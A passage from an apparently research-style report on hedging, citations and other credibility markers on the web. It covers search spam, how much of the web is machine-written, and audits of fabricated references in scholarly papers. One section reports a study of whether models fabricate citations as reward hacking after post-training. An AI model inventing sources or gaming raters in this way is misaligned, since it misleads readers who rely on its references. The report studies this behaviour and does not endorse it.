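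Bevendorff and colleagues found mixed results. Google's ranking updates removed a good deal of spam, particularly in August and September 2022, but affiliate pages became more common again between updates. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing started with more and reduced it further. Vocabulary on the pages became less varied at all three search engines, which they take as a sign of declining text quality.

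None of this measures epistemic markers. Affiliate links show that a publisher gets paid, and Wirecutter, which the study cites as an authentic review site, uses them too. The closest thing to a marker in the data is a heading with a phrase such as "we've tested", but the study used these headings only to help identify reviews and didn't check whether any testing had been done.

Later studies don't fill the gap. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), only about 36% of the web addresses that Google returned for a query in October 2023 were still in its results the following March. Yet the average quality of the domains barely changed, despite three core updates and two spam updates during the study. The quality measure covers whole domains, so it can't detect a bad review section on a good magazine's site. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) compares search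 engines on more than 1,000 queries for coding advice, all from October 2023, so it can't show a trend.

Nobody seems to have counted markers on web pages before and after Google published its guidance. The claim that the guidance caused the markers to spread therefore rests on individual cases, SEO agencies' advice, and the fact that publishers had a reason to comply. The claim is believable, though printed magazines listed pros and cons long before Google existed, and lawyers have their own reasons to add disclaimers to medical pages. Some evidence also suggests that optimization can backfire. Bevendorff and colleagues cite a user study of medical websites by Schultheiß and colleagues, in which people saw less expertise in the more heavily optimized pages.

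Testing whether Google's guidance led publishers to add "how we tested" sections would require comparing archived pages from before and after the 2021 review update, including pages from sites that get few of their readers from search. If the sections became more common at the same rate on those sites as on others, the guidance would be a poor explanation.

### Seals, checklists and leaving the page

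People had already tried to judge websites by visible signs of care, with mixed results. In 1996 the Health On the Net Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, launched the HONcode, a set of eight principles for health websites. Its requirements included giving authors' qualifications, citing sources, backing claims about treatments with balanced evidence and disclosing funding. The foundation reviewed the sites that applied and let those that passed display a seal, but it did not certify that their medical information was correct. It ended the scheme in 2022.

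Students learned something similar from checklists. The CRAAP test, which a librarian at California State University, Chico, introduced in 2004, is a list of questions about a source's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. These criteria are sensible, but a student can answer many of the questions without leaving the page. The student can note a recent date, an author with a degree and a list of references, all chosen by whoever made the page.

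Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, compared this way of reading with what professionals do. They watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. One task involved two articles about bullying, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the field's main professional body, and the other from the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did.

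The historians and students tended to read down the page and were often taken in by official-looking logos and domain names. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to find what other people said about the organization, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time. The study was small, and fact-checkers do this for a living, but the historians were careful readers too, and reading the page closely was the wrong way to judge it.

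Google teaches raters much the same habit in its handbook. It suggests searching for a company while excluding the company's own website from the results. One example is a shop that sells children's jungle gyms. The site looks fine, but reviews elsewhere describe customers who paid and received nothing.

The method depends on the other sites being independent. According to *GEOHunter* (2026), some operations persuade readers with many sources that only appear independent. A fact-checker who opens five tabs might find that the same company wrote every page. *GEOHunter* adds that AI search gives publishers a further reason to plant such pages, because it can repeat their content to people who never visit the sites.

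## Why does machine-written text hedge, balance and cite, and how much of the web is it?

A language model can write a publisher a "pros and cons" section in seconds, with caveats and a list of references. This style probably comes partly from the text the model first trained on, partly from the later training that turned it into an assistant, and partly from the publisher's instructions. In the one experiment that followed models through the later training, they came to cite far more often and to invent many more references. Measurements disagree on whether machines hedge more than people. About a tenth of English-language web pages now show signs of machine writing, but nobody knows how many of those contain unsupported hedges and citations.

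### Where the manner could come from

A model trained on many encyclopedia entries and research papers can write like them. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain the em dashes in machine-written text in this way. Journalists and academics use a lot of em dashes, and if their writing makes up too much of the training text, the model will overuse them. Hedges like "the evidence suggests" could have the same origin, although the study didn't look at them.

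Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because base models, which have only had this first training, tend to write more like people than finished assistants do. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that base models generally matched the style of human texts in different genres better than assistants did. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment in which models continued human texts for 500 words. The assistants used participial clauses (such as "making it a popular choice") two to five times as often as people did, and Llama base models came closer to the human texts. Both results suggest that the later training changes a model's style a good deal, though neither is about epistemic markers.

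That later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rater with two minutes can see that an answer cites three papers but can't check all three, so preference training could teach a model to cite more papers, whether or not they exist.

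The incentive to hedge is less clear. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three language models acted as peer reviewers, and all three gave confidently worded papers lower scores after hedges were added. If the raters in preference training also score hedged text lower, that training should discourage hedging.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also provides evidence against a general tendency to add references. It reports that models are less likely than people to produce references in scientific text, and that they often delete existing ones when asked to improve a draft. So a good deal may depend on the request. A publisher can paste an SEO agency's checklist into a prompt and ask for peer-reviewed sources, limitations and a list of drawbacks. Nobody seems to have collected the prompts that publishers use, but an experimenter can test the effect of the request by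 varying it while keeping the model fixed.

### What happens when someone asks for sources

Naboulsi (2026) did this with 900 questions in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* It is a single-author preprint, but Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis before querying any model. The questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions ask for well-known works, 100 for real works that few others cite, and 100 for works that don't exist, so an honest answer can't cite any.

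Twelve saved versions of open models, called checkpoints, answered every question from memory under each of four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. The checkpoints came from two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one of OLMo 2, each saved as a base model and after each of three stages of post-training. An automated checker, which makes some mistakes, then looked up the citations. The table gives the share of answers with at least one citation, across all four prompts.

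| Model | Base | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

As the models cited more, they also fabricated more references. For the rarely cited works, the estimated chance that an answer contained at least one fabricated reference rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. The base models' figure was low because most of their answers cited nothing.

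Most of the increase had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were ten times as high after that stage and 17 times as high after preference training, and the last stage added nothing. This is awkward for the theory that raters' preferences are to blame, because most of the change came before that stage. Preference training did have some effect, though. The number of citations per answer rose by between 53% and 75% during it. (Whoever chose the example answers may also have liked ones that looked well sourced, so preferences could have got in earlier.)

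The prompt had a larger effect. Under a neutral prompt, 34.2% of answers from post-trained models contained a fabricated reference. When the prompt also asked for at least two academic citations, 73.7% did, a rise of 39.5 points. In base models, the same request lowered the figure from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because the models stopped citing. The two changes differ by 47.8 points, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

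Asking for sources also tends to produce a longer answer, which has more room for mistakes. To control for length, one prompt asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated material in about 45% of their answers to this prompt, about 28 percentage points less than when they were asked for citations.

Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, and the interaction shrank slightly, to 41.5 points. One of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, as the assistants did. Naboulsi doesn't know why. This exception makes the result for base models less certain than the rise in post-trained models.

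### Reward hacking or obedience?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy while doing worse at what the proxy stands for. Naboulsi hypothesized that post-training had taught models to do this by winning approval with citations that only look real. The hypothesis predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for rarely cited works, where faking would help a model most. The prediction failed, as the odds of fabrication grew only 1.09 times as fast with each stage of training for rarely cited works as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21).

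The original experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so it could well have missed one. The second failure is harder to dismiss, because the three extra checkpoints raised that chance to 83% and the estimate fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), below 1 rather than above it as predicted.

The rival explanation is that post-trained models are simply following instructions. If someone asks for two citations and the model can't look anything up, complying will often mean making them up, even if no rater rewarded a fake. Naboulsi concedes that the experiment can't distinguish this from reward hacking, and that doing so would require changing the reward during training. The failed prediction doesn't settle the question either, because a model that is only following instructions should also invent more where it remembers less. The distinction matters little to someone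 reading the resulting web page.

Naboulsi also tested whether a careless judge would prefer the post-trained answers. The judge was a small statistical model that was given only four surface features: the number of citations, how standard their format was, and how plausible the authors' names and the journals or courts looked. It chose the post-trained answer over the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference therefore came from the number of citations, with little sign that convincing detail contributed. The model was only a stand-in for the raters who shaped Llama and OLMo, whose choices Naboulsi didn't examine.

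In a last experiment, a simple classifier used the smaller Llama model's internal activity to tell fabricated citations from real ones. Given one of each, it would pick out the fabricated one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. So the model's internal activity contains some trace of the difference, but that doesn't show that the model "knows" a citation is fake, let alone that it is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

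These are all open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and none had access to search. Publishers who use a large commercial assistant that can look up papers may get fewer fabrications, but Naboulsi makes no claim about those systems.

### Do machines hedge more than people?

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026), a single-author preprint, provides the best evidence that machine-written text hedges. It compares 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bakhshi separates markers that ground a claim in evidence from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without giving a basis. The models produced 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, about twice the rate of either human group. They produced 0.242 per sentence of the markers that Bakhshi counts as evidence-based, compared with 0.283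 for experts and 0.182 for non-experts.

The models also ended 24% of their essays by leaving the question open, compared with 2.7% for experts and 8% for non-experts. This looks a lot like surface mimicry, and Bakhshi suggests that phrases such as "remains an open question" have become automatic.

But the prompt told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", an instruction the human writers didn't get. Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced the models' performed hesitancy. It could just as easily have increased it, since a model can follow the instruction by sounding uncertain even when it has nothing to be uncertain about. A language model also did the labelling, without a formal check against human coders, and it judged hedges one sentence at a time, so it could easily have labelled an empty "may" as genuine.

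In other settings, people hedge more than models. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people advising quiz-takers used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than models did. In *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026), human facilitators hedged slightly more than Llama did in the same role, but the effect was weak and most turns by both contained no hedge.

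How people set up the models also affects how much they hedge. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) counts hedges in reports written by teams of language-model agents. Reports from hierarchical teams had 5.0 hedges per thousand words, while those from flat teams had 3.3. Both figures are far below the 14.6 that Hyland found in research articles, but he used a different word list, so the comparison is loose.

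If machines really did hedge more, hedges might have become more common in fields where researchers took up ChatGPT. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, looked at the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, which are papers that scientists post before peer review. For each feature of the writing they fitted a line with a possible bend in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out:

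*y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I(t) + β₃T(t) + error*

Here *y(t)* is the average rate of the feature in month *t*. *I(t)* switches from 0 to 1 in November 2022 and allows for a sudden jump. *T(t)* counts the months since then, so *β₃* measures how much the slope changed.

The slope for hedging fell by 1.31 standard deviations a year in artificial intelligence, 0.98 in statistics and 0.56 in quantitative biology, and rose by 0.81 in medicine. A fall in the slope doesn't have to mean fewer hedges, because hedging may still be increasing, but more slowly. Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute any single change to language models. Hedging in research articles was already declining before ChatGPT, according to a 2023 study cited in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026).

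Machine-written text seems to have no characteristic rate of hedging. Models hedge heavily in essays when the prompt mentions uncertainty, and lightly when writing to persuade. A filter that rewarded hedges would therefore favour some machine-written pages and penalize others, depending largely on what the publisher asked for.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

For the Pew study, Bestvater and colleagues took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of Common Crawl's 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, and ran the text through a detector from the company Pangram. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages showed significant signs of machine writing or editing. In samples from 2026, the share was about 9% for .com addresses, 5% for .org, and 1% for .edu and .gov.

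The 10% figure seems low partly because many pages in a crawl are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl have a machine-readable date, and Pew Research Center warns that those pages are not a random subset. The 35% is therefore based on at most about 1,500 pages, probably from sites whose software adds dates automatically.

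Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found the same share using a different method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive from August 2022 to May 2025, and by the end they classed roughly 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. A "website" here is a single page that the Archive first captured that month, with no more than one page per site, so a spammer with a thousand sites can appear a thousand times and a large newspaper only once. They kept only English text and judged each page by its longest paragraph, dropping the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.

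The agreement between the two studies is less impressive than it looks. Pew's 35% covers everything dated from December 2022 to July 2026, including the early months when few people used these tools. The figure from Dolezal and colleagues describes new pages around the middle of 2025. There was no strong reason for the two to match. Both teams also used detectors from Pangram, so a weakness common to those detectors would affect both results. (Pangram gave Dolezal and colleagues a research grant to use its product, but they say they applied only after their own tests had led them to choose it.)

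In those tests, Pangram's commercial detector made no errors on texts longer than 50 words, but there were only 20 machine-written and 20 human texts at each length. Web pages from before ChatGPT provide a better check on false alarms, because almost all of them should be human-written. Dolezal and colleagues found a machine-written share of about zero among those pages. Pew's main detector, a free version with public weights, flagged about 1% of them.

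Pew also compared the free detector with the commercial one on 62,370 pages, and they agreed on 96%. Agreement would be high even by chance, because most pages are plainly human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61. If the two detectors flag about the same number of pages, each passed more than a third of the pages the other flagged. These disagreements mostly cancel out, so the estimated share of machine-written pages is still fairly trustworthy, but a verdict on any single page is much less so.

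Both figures also include pages that may be only partly machine-written. Dolezal and colleagues include pages that a person wrote with some help from a model, and Pew counts any page that scores at least 0.2 on a scale where 1 means fully machine-written. An article whose author had a model tidy up her English could be counted the same way as one from a site that generates ten thousand articles overnight.

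Pew's 10% is the more useful number for training data, because corpus builders start from whole crawls, not only new pages. Those crawls are also changing quickly. Pew's detector flagged only 3.8% of .com pages in the first half of 2024, the year FineWeb came out, and perhaps a quarter of those were false alarms.

### Has the web become less accurate or less well sourced?

In a survey by Dolezal and colleagues, most American adults agreed that they were running into more false information as AI content spread, and that articles were giving fewer links to outside sources. (The published percentages for the false-information question add up to 110%, so at least one is a misprint.) The researchers also measured six properties of sampled web pages for each month and correlated them with that month's AI share. The results did not support either belief.

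| Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of style between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Compressibility of the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |

As machine writing spread, the web became more cheerful and more repetitive, and 33 samples were enough to detect both changes. The result for false claims was not statistically significant, but it deserves as much attention. The correlation between false claims and the AI share was negative, the opposite of what people feared. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.16 if the months are independent, which rules out a strong and steady rise in errors alongside the AI share.

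The test could have missed a weaker rise. With 33 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 in either direction to be significant, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.47 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The monthly error rates were also noisy. Fifty people each checked up to five claims in each of five articles, which comes to at most 1,250 claims, or about 38 a month.

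If 10% of claims on human pages and 20% on machine-written pages were false (both numbers are invented), the overall error rate would rise from 10% to 13.5% as the machine share grew from zero to 35%. But a monthly rate based on 38 claims varies by about five points by chance, so even with this doubling of errors on machine-written pages, the correlation would be only about 0.2, and the test would miss it roughly four times in five. The observed correlation was negative, which is some evidence against a doubling, but smaller differences remain quite possible.

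Comparing machine-written and human pages from the same month would be a stronger test. Dolezal and colleagues give averages for the two groups only on tone and similarity. Machine-written pages averaged 0.70 for positive sentiment, against 0.34 for human pages. For errors and links, they give only the monthly correlations.

The error measure would also have missed most surface mimicry. A language model chose which claims to check and was told to skip opinions, predictions and vague statements. Only claims that the checkers could refute counted as false, so the hollow coffee answer would have been very unlikely to register as an error. A fabricated reference might well have been marked "not enough evidence", since failing to find a paper doesn't prove that it doesn't exist.

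Links are a rough measure of sourcing too. Dolezal and colleagues say they removed menus, headers and footers, then counted every remaining link. A link to a shop counted as much as a link to a clinical trial, and a reference printed without a link didn't count. Their result doesn't support the idea that machine-written pages link to fewer sources, but it can't show whether the linked pages back up the text.

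Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between early 2023 and early 2026. So did a set of words that models overuse, such as "delve", "crucial" and "pivotal". None of these words is a hedge, and several strengthen a claim.

No one seems to have counted hollow markers on either machine-written or human-written pages. Multiplying Pew's 10% by Naboulsi's fabrication rates would not give that count, because Naboulsi's questions are all requests for specific works, a third of which don't exist, and few web pages are written in response to such requests.

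## How far have fabricated references spread?

Fabricated references have turned up in every field where auditors have looked for them, and they have become much more common since 2024. They still affect a small minority of papers, between one in 650 and one in 20 of those from 2025, depending on the audit. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the auditors counted and which references they could check. Outside scholarly publishing, the evidence is mostly individual cases, and hardly anyone has counted fabricated references on ordinary web pages.

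### What a fake looks like

A convincing fabricated reference consists mostly of real parts. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, describe one that an AI model produced for a 2025 study. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions". The article doesn't exist, but Schleider has published research on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have published with her. The journal, the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, is real, and the volume and page numbers are plausible. The DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins the way that journal's DOIs do but leads nowhere. A psychologist who knows these names might find the reference more convincing than someone who doesn't.

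Other fakes contain a whole real title. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found a reference to the real paper "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be". The venue and DOI were correct, but the three listed authors, all prominent in computing education, had not written it. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 bad references in their field's literature. Of these, 17 were hybrids of this kind, all with at least some invented or wrong author names. The other 13 seemed to be entirely invented.

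A reference's DOI can also be wrong. Naddaf and Quill report that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of his 2021 preprint, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said the team had used ChatGPT to help find references, and that this one was "a corrupted citation" that slipped in during drafting.

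A hybrid is a borderline case, since part of it points to a real work. Ordinary citation errors are different and much older. In one computing paper, a citation carelessly omits two of six names from the middle of the author list, but readers can still find the study. References to non-existent sources also predate chatbots. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites early citation research that had already found them, as well as an estimate that authors copy a substantial fraction of their citations without reading the original.

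Unsupported citations, like the hollow coffee answer's citation of Seal and colleagues, refer to real papers, so checking that the paper exists won't catch them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, believe that such citations are more common than invented ones and harder to detect. The audits below don't count unsupported citations.

### Checking references one at a time

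In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who audited 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* (2026) reproduces much of the letter.

Topaz and colleagues' program checked only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that carried a PubMed identifier. It looked up the record behind each identifier and compared it with the details in the reference. When they didn't match, the program screened out formatting problems, partly with a language model, and then searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers counted the reference as fabricated if none of the four had the title, and as having the wrong identifier if any of them did.

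They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate of fabricated references rose faster than the rate of affected papers, from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers. Dividing one rate by the other gives an average of about 1.1 fabricated references per affected paper in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026.

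Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing the program's verdicts and put its precision at 91%, so about one in eleven of the 4,046 it flagged may be a false alarm. They did not measure how many fakes it missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but said the letter left out considerable detail about its methods (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

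The timing fits language models as the cause. Papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, and the steep rise began in mid-2024, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. But Topaz and colleagues don't rule out changes in indexing or more activity by paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of papers. Two authors appeared on eleven papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. Review articles, which guideline writers rely on, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers.

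The same team later audited 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing, checking only references that had a DOI. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), a copy of Columbia's press release, reports 1,135 fabricated references in 619 papers. The share of affected papers rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. Two independent experts reviewed 400 flagged references and confirmed 85.8% of them. Physics had more than twice the rate of computer science, even though other audits single out computer science as badly affected. Computer scientists often cite preprints and conference papers without a DOI, and this audit would have skipped those references.

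### Estimating an excess

Zhao and colleagues arrived at a much larger number without deciding whether any particular reference was fake. They took 111 million references from four collections: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) and a tenth of PubMed Central's recent papers. They searched for every title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and 95.1% matched. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

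Some real works fail every search because they are obscure or because a program garbled the title. That share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the normal error rate and attributed the rise above it to language models. They fitted a regression, but the idea is a subtraction:

*h(t) = u(t) − u₀*

Here *u(t)* is the share of references in month *t* that match nothing, *u₀* is that share before ChatGPT, and *h(t)* is the estimated share that is fabricated. In August 2025, *h* was 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.27% for PubMed Central, 0.39% for arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN, or about 12,700 fabricated references that month. If the trends continued to December, the estimated total for the year would be 146,932, though the method can't justify that much precision.

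The subtraction cancels out ordinary citation errors, as long as people keep making them at the same rate. But it also counts as fabrication anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against such other causes. On arXiv, subfields with more linguistic signs of machine writing also had more of the excess (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

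They estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in just over three years. Papers in the sample had 51 references on average, so a rate of 0.27% means about 1,390 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* figure for the last quarter of 2025 is 51.3 per 10,000 papers.

Most of this gap probably comes from the identifiers. An invented work has no PubMed identifier of its own, so it could enter the *Lancet* count only if a person or program had attached another paper's identifier to it. A fake without one was among the 23% of references that Topaz and colleagues set aside, along with websites and books. The *Lancet* count could therefore be accurate for the references it covers and still miss most of the fabricated ones, but that doesn't prove that all of the excess in the other study is fabrication.

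### Audits that people checked by hand

For the *Nature* feature, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells citation checking. The company ran its tool on more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn at random from five large publishers, and ranked them by risk. *Nature*'s journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious and found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. The works were genuine in 22, and the journalists couldn't reach a conclusion about the other 13.

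If 65 in 4,000 held for all of the 7 million or so scholarly publications from 2025, more than 110,000 of them would contain an invalid reference. Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 90,000 to 140,000. The journalists also left unchecked a few hundred publications that carried some risk, and smaller publishers, which have less money for screening, weren't in the sample. Both probably make the estimate too low. (It is tempting to take 110,000 and 146,932 as confirming each other, but one counts publications and the other counts references.)

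Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, audited 17,842 papers from three series of language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. They looked for references that mentioned one of these venues or arXiv, and compared each title with titles in several databases:

*similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title)*

where *d* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other. If nothing reached 0.9, they checked the reference by hand. This flagged 2,950 papers and they confirmed 295, so nine in ten flagged papers were false alarms. The share with a confirmed fake went from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. The following year, the organizers of ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks, as Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious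 Citations*.

For *GhostCite*, 16 people spent about a month checking 2,530 suspicious references from 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. Xu and colleagues confirmed that 739 of them, in 604 papers, were invalid. The share of papers with an invalid reference was 1.61% in 2025, but it already averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024, and nearly three of those five years came before ChatGPT, so the growth looks less dramatic than in the other audits. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) quotes a higher figure for similar venues, from an automated audit that found at least two probable fakes in about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025.

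The computing-education audit was the strictest. Denny and colleagues started from 113,588 references in papers published since 2021. They counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches found no valid record of it and they could show that it contained false information. That left the 30 references mentioned above, in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's largest venue in the data, the count rose from 3 to 17 in a year. Of the 828 references they examined for wrong authors, 229 were correct in the published PDF, and the errors were in the publisher's database.

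### Why the numbers disagree

The table compares five audits that give a rate for papers published in 2025.

| Audit | References it could catch | What counted as fabricated | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, physical sciences and computing | Those with a DOI | Title not found in online databases | 0.15% |
| Topaz and colleagues, biomedicine | Those with a PubMed identifier | Title in none of four databases | 0.22% |
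| Xu and colleagues | All, at AI and security venues | Title not traceable, after a check by hand | 1.61% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Those in the 100 most suspicious of 4,000 publications | Work not found by hand | At least 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Those that mention ACL venues or arXiv | No matching work, or at least two key details wrong | 2.59% |

The two lowest rates come from the audits that required an identifier. The audits also cover different fields, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to method. But each audit would miss some fabricated references, which would lower its count. For instance, Denny and colleagues found 73,968 references that matched nothing in their publisher's library, but followed up only the 904 that seemed to cite a computing-education venue, so they would have missed a fake article attributed to a psychology journal.

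Estimates also depend on how a study defines a fabricated reference. Zhao and colleagues check only whether the title exists, so they would have counted the 17 hybrids in the computing-education audit as real.

Loose matching causes the opposite error. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 references in 50 surveys of AI research and reported that 17% were "phantoms" that led to no work. By the paper's own breakdown, 78.5% of the phantoms were real papers whose references a program had garbled while reading the PDF. Only 48, or 0.9% of all the references, looked like pure invention. The paper now has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

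### Invented works that get cited again

A fabricated reference can end up in a scholarly index. Sakai and colleagues describe a supposed ACL 2024 paper by Chen, Kumar and Yang on "distraction-based attack prompts". The named authors never published it there, and no paper with a similar title exists. Yet Google Scholar listed it with its own identification number, and at least two real papers cite it. An author who looked it up before citing it would have found an entry that seemed to confirm it existed.

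This is one reason not to assume that everyone with a fabricated reference pasted it from a chatbot. It also interferes with the audits. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing the same title, so a fake that enough people had copied could have counted as real. In all four collections, they found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

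In the worst medical paper that Topaz and colleagues describe, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Other papers had already cited some of these, and some had reached systematic reviews that inform patient care, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*.

How fast could copying spoil the literature? İlter offers a simple model in which each generation of surveys takes its references from the one before, and a share *p* goes bad each time. After *t* generations the share of good references is

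*G(t) = G(0) × (1 − p)ᵗ*

With *p* at 17%, half of the good references are gone after 3.7 generations. With *p* at 0.9%, the share that looked like pure invention, it takes about 79. The model also assumes that nobody ever corrects a reference or goes back to the original, so even 79 is probably an underestimate. Re-citation does happen, but nobody has measured its speed well enough to forecast a collapse.

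### What publishers and repositories do about it

When the auditors looked, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit and had retracted two of the 619 papers in the later one. Topaz told Retraction Watch that correction may be more proportionate than retraction when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two. But Cabanac thinks a paper with fabricated references should not be in the literature at all. The journal that miscited him corrected its paper about two months after he reported it.

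Ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that whether a fabricated reference counts as research misconduct depends on how the reference is used. In a review article, the cited works are the data, so they argue that inventing one can amount to fabricating data.

Editors have more power before publication. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references. The organizers of ICLR 2026, an AI conference, had a checking company screen more than 700,000 citations. The company flagged citations in around 1,000 manuscripts, and the organizers rejected the manuscripts with confirmed fakes. The preprint server arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban for submitting unchecked AI output, including invented sources.

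Evidence on whether such screening works is conflicting. Grounded AI says that its tool flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch many of them. (The company sells the tool, but this claim makes its customers look better more than it promotes the tool.) Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the untraceable references were still in the published versions. Both findings could be true, because the second excludes preprints that journals rejected. Editors may turn away many bad papers while hardly changing the reference lists of those they accept. At arXiv, moderators reject papers with fabricated references disproportionately often, but an estimated 78.8% of such references still get through.

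### Beyond scholarly papers

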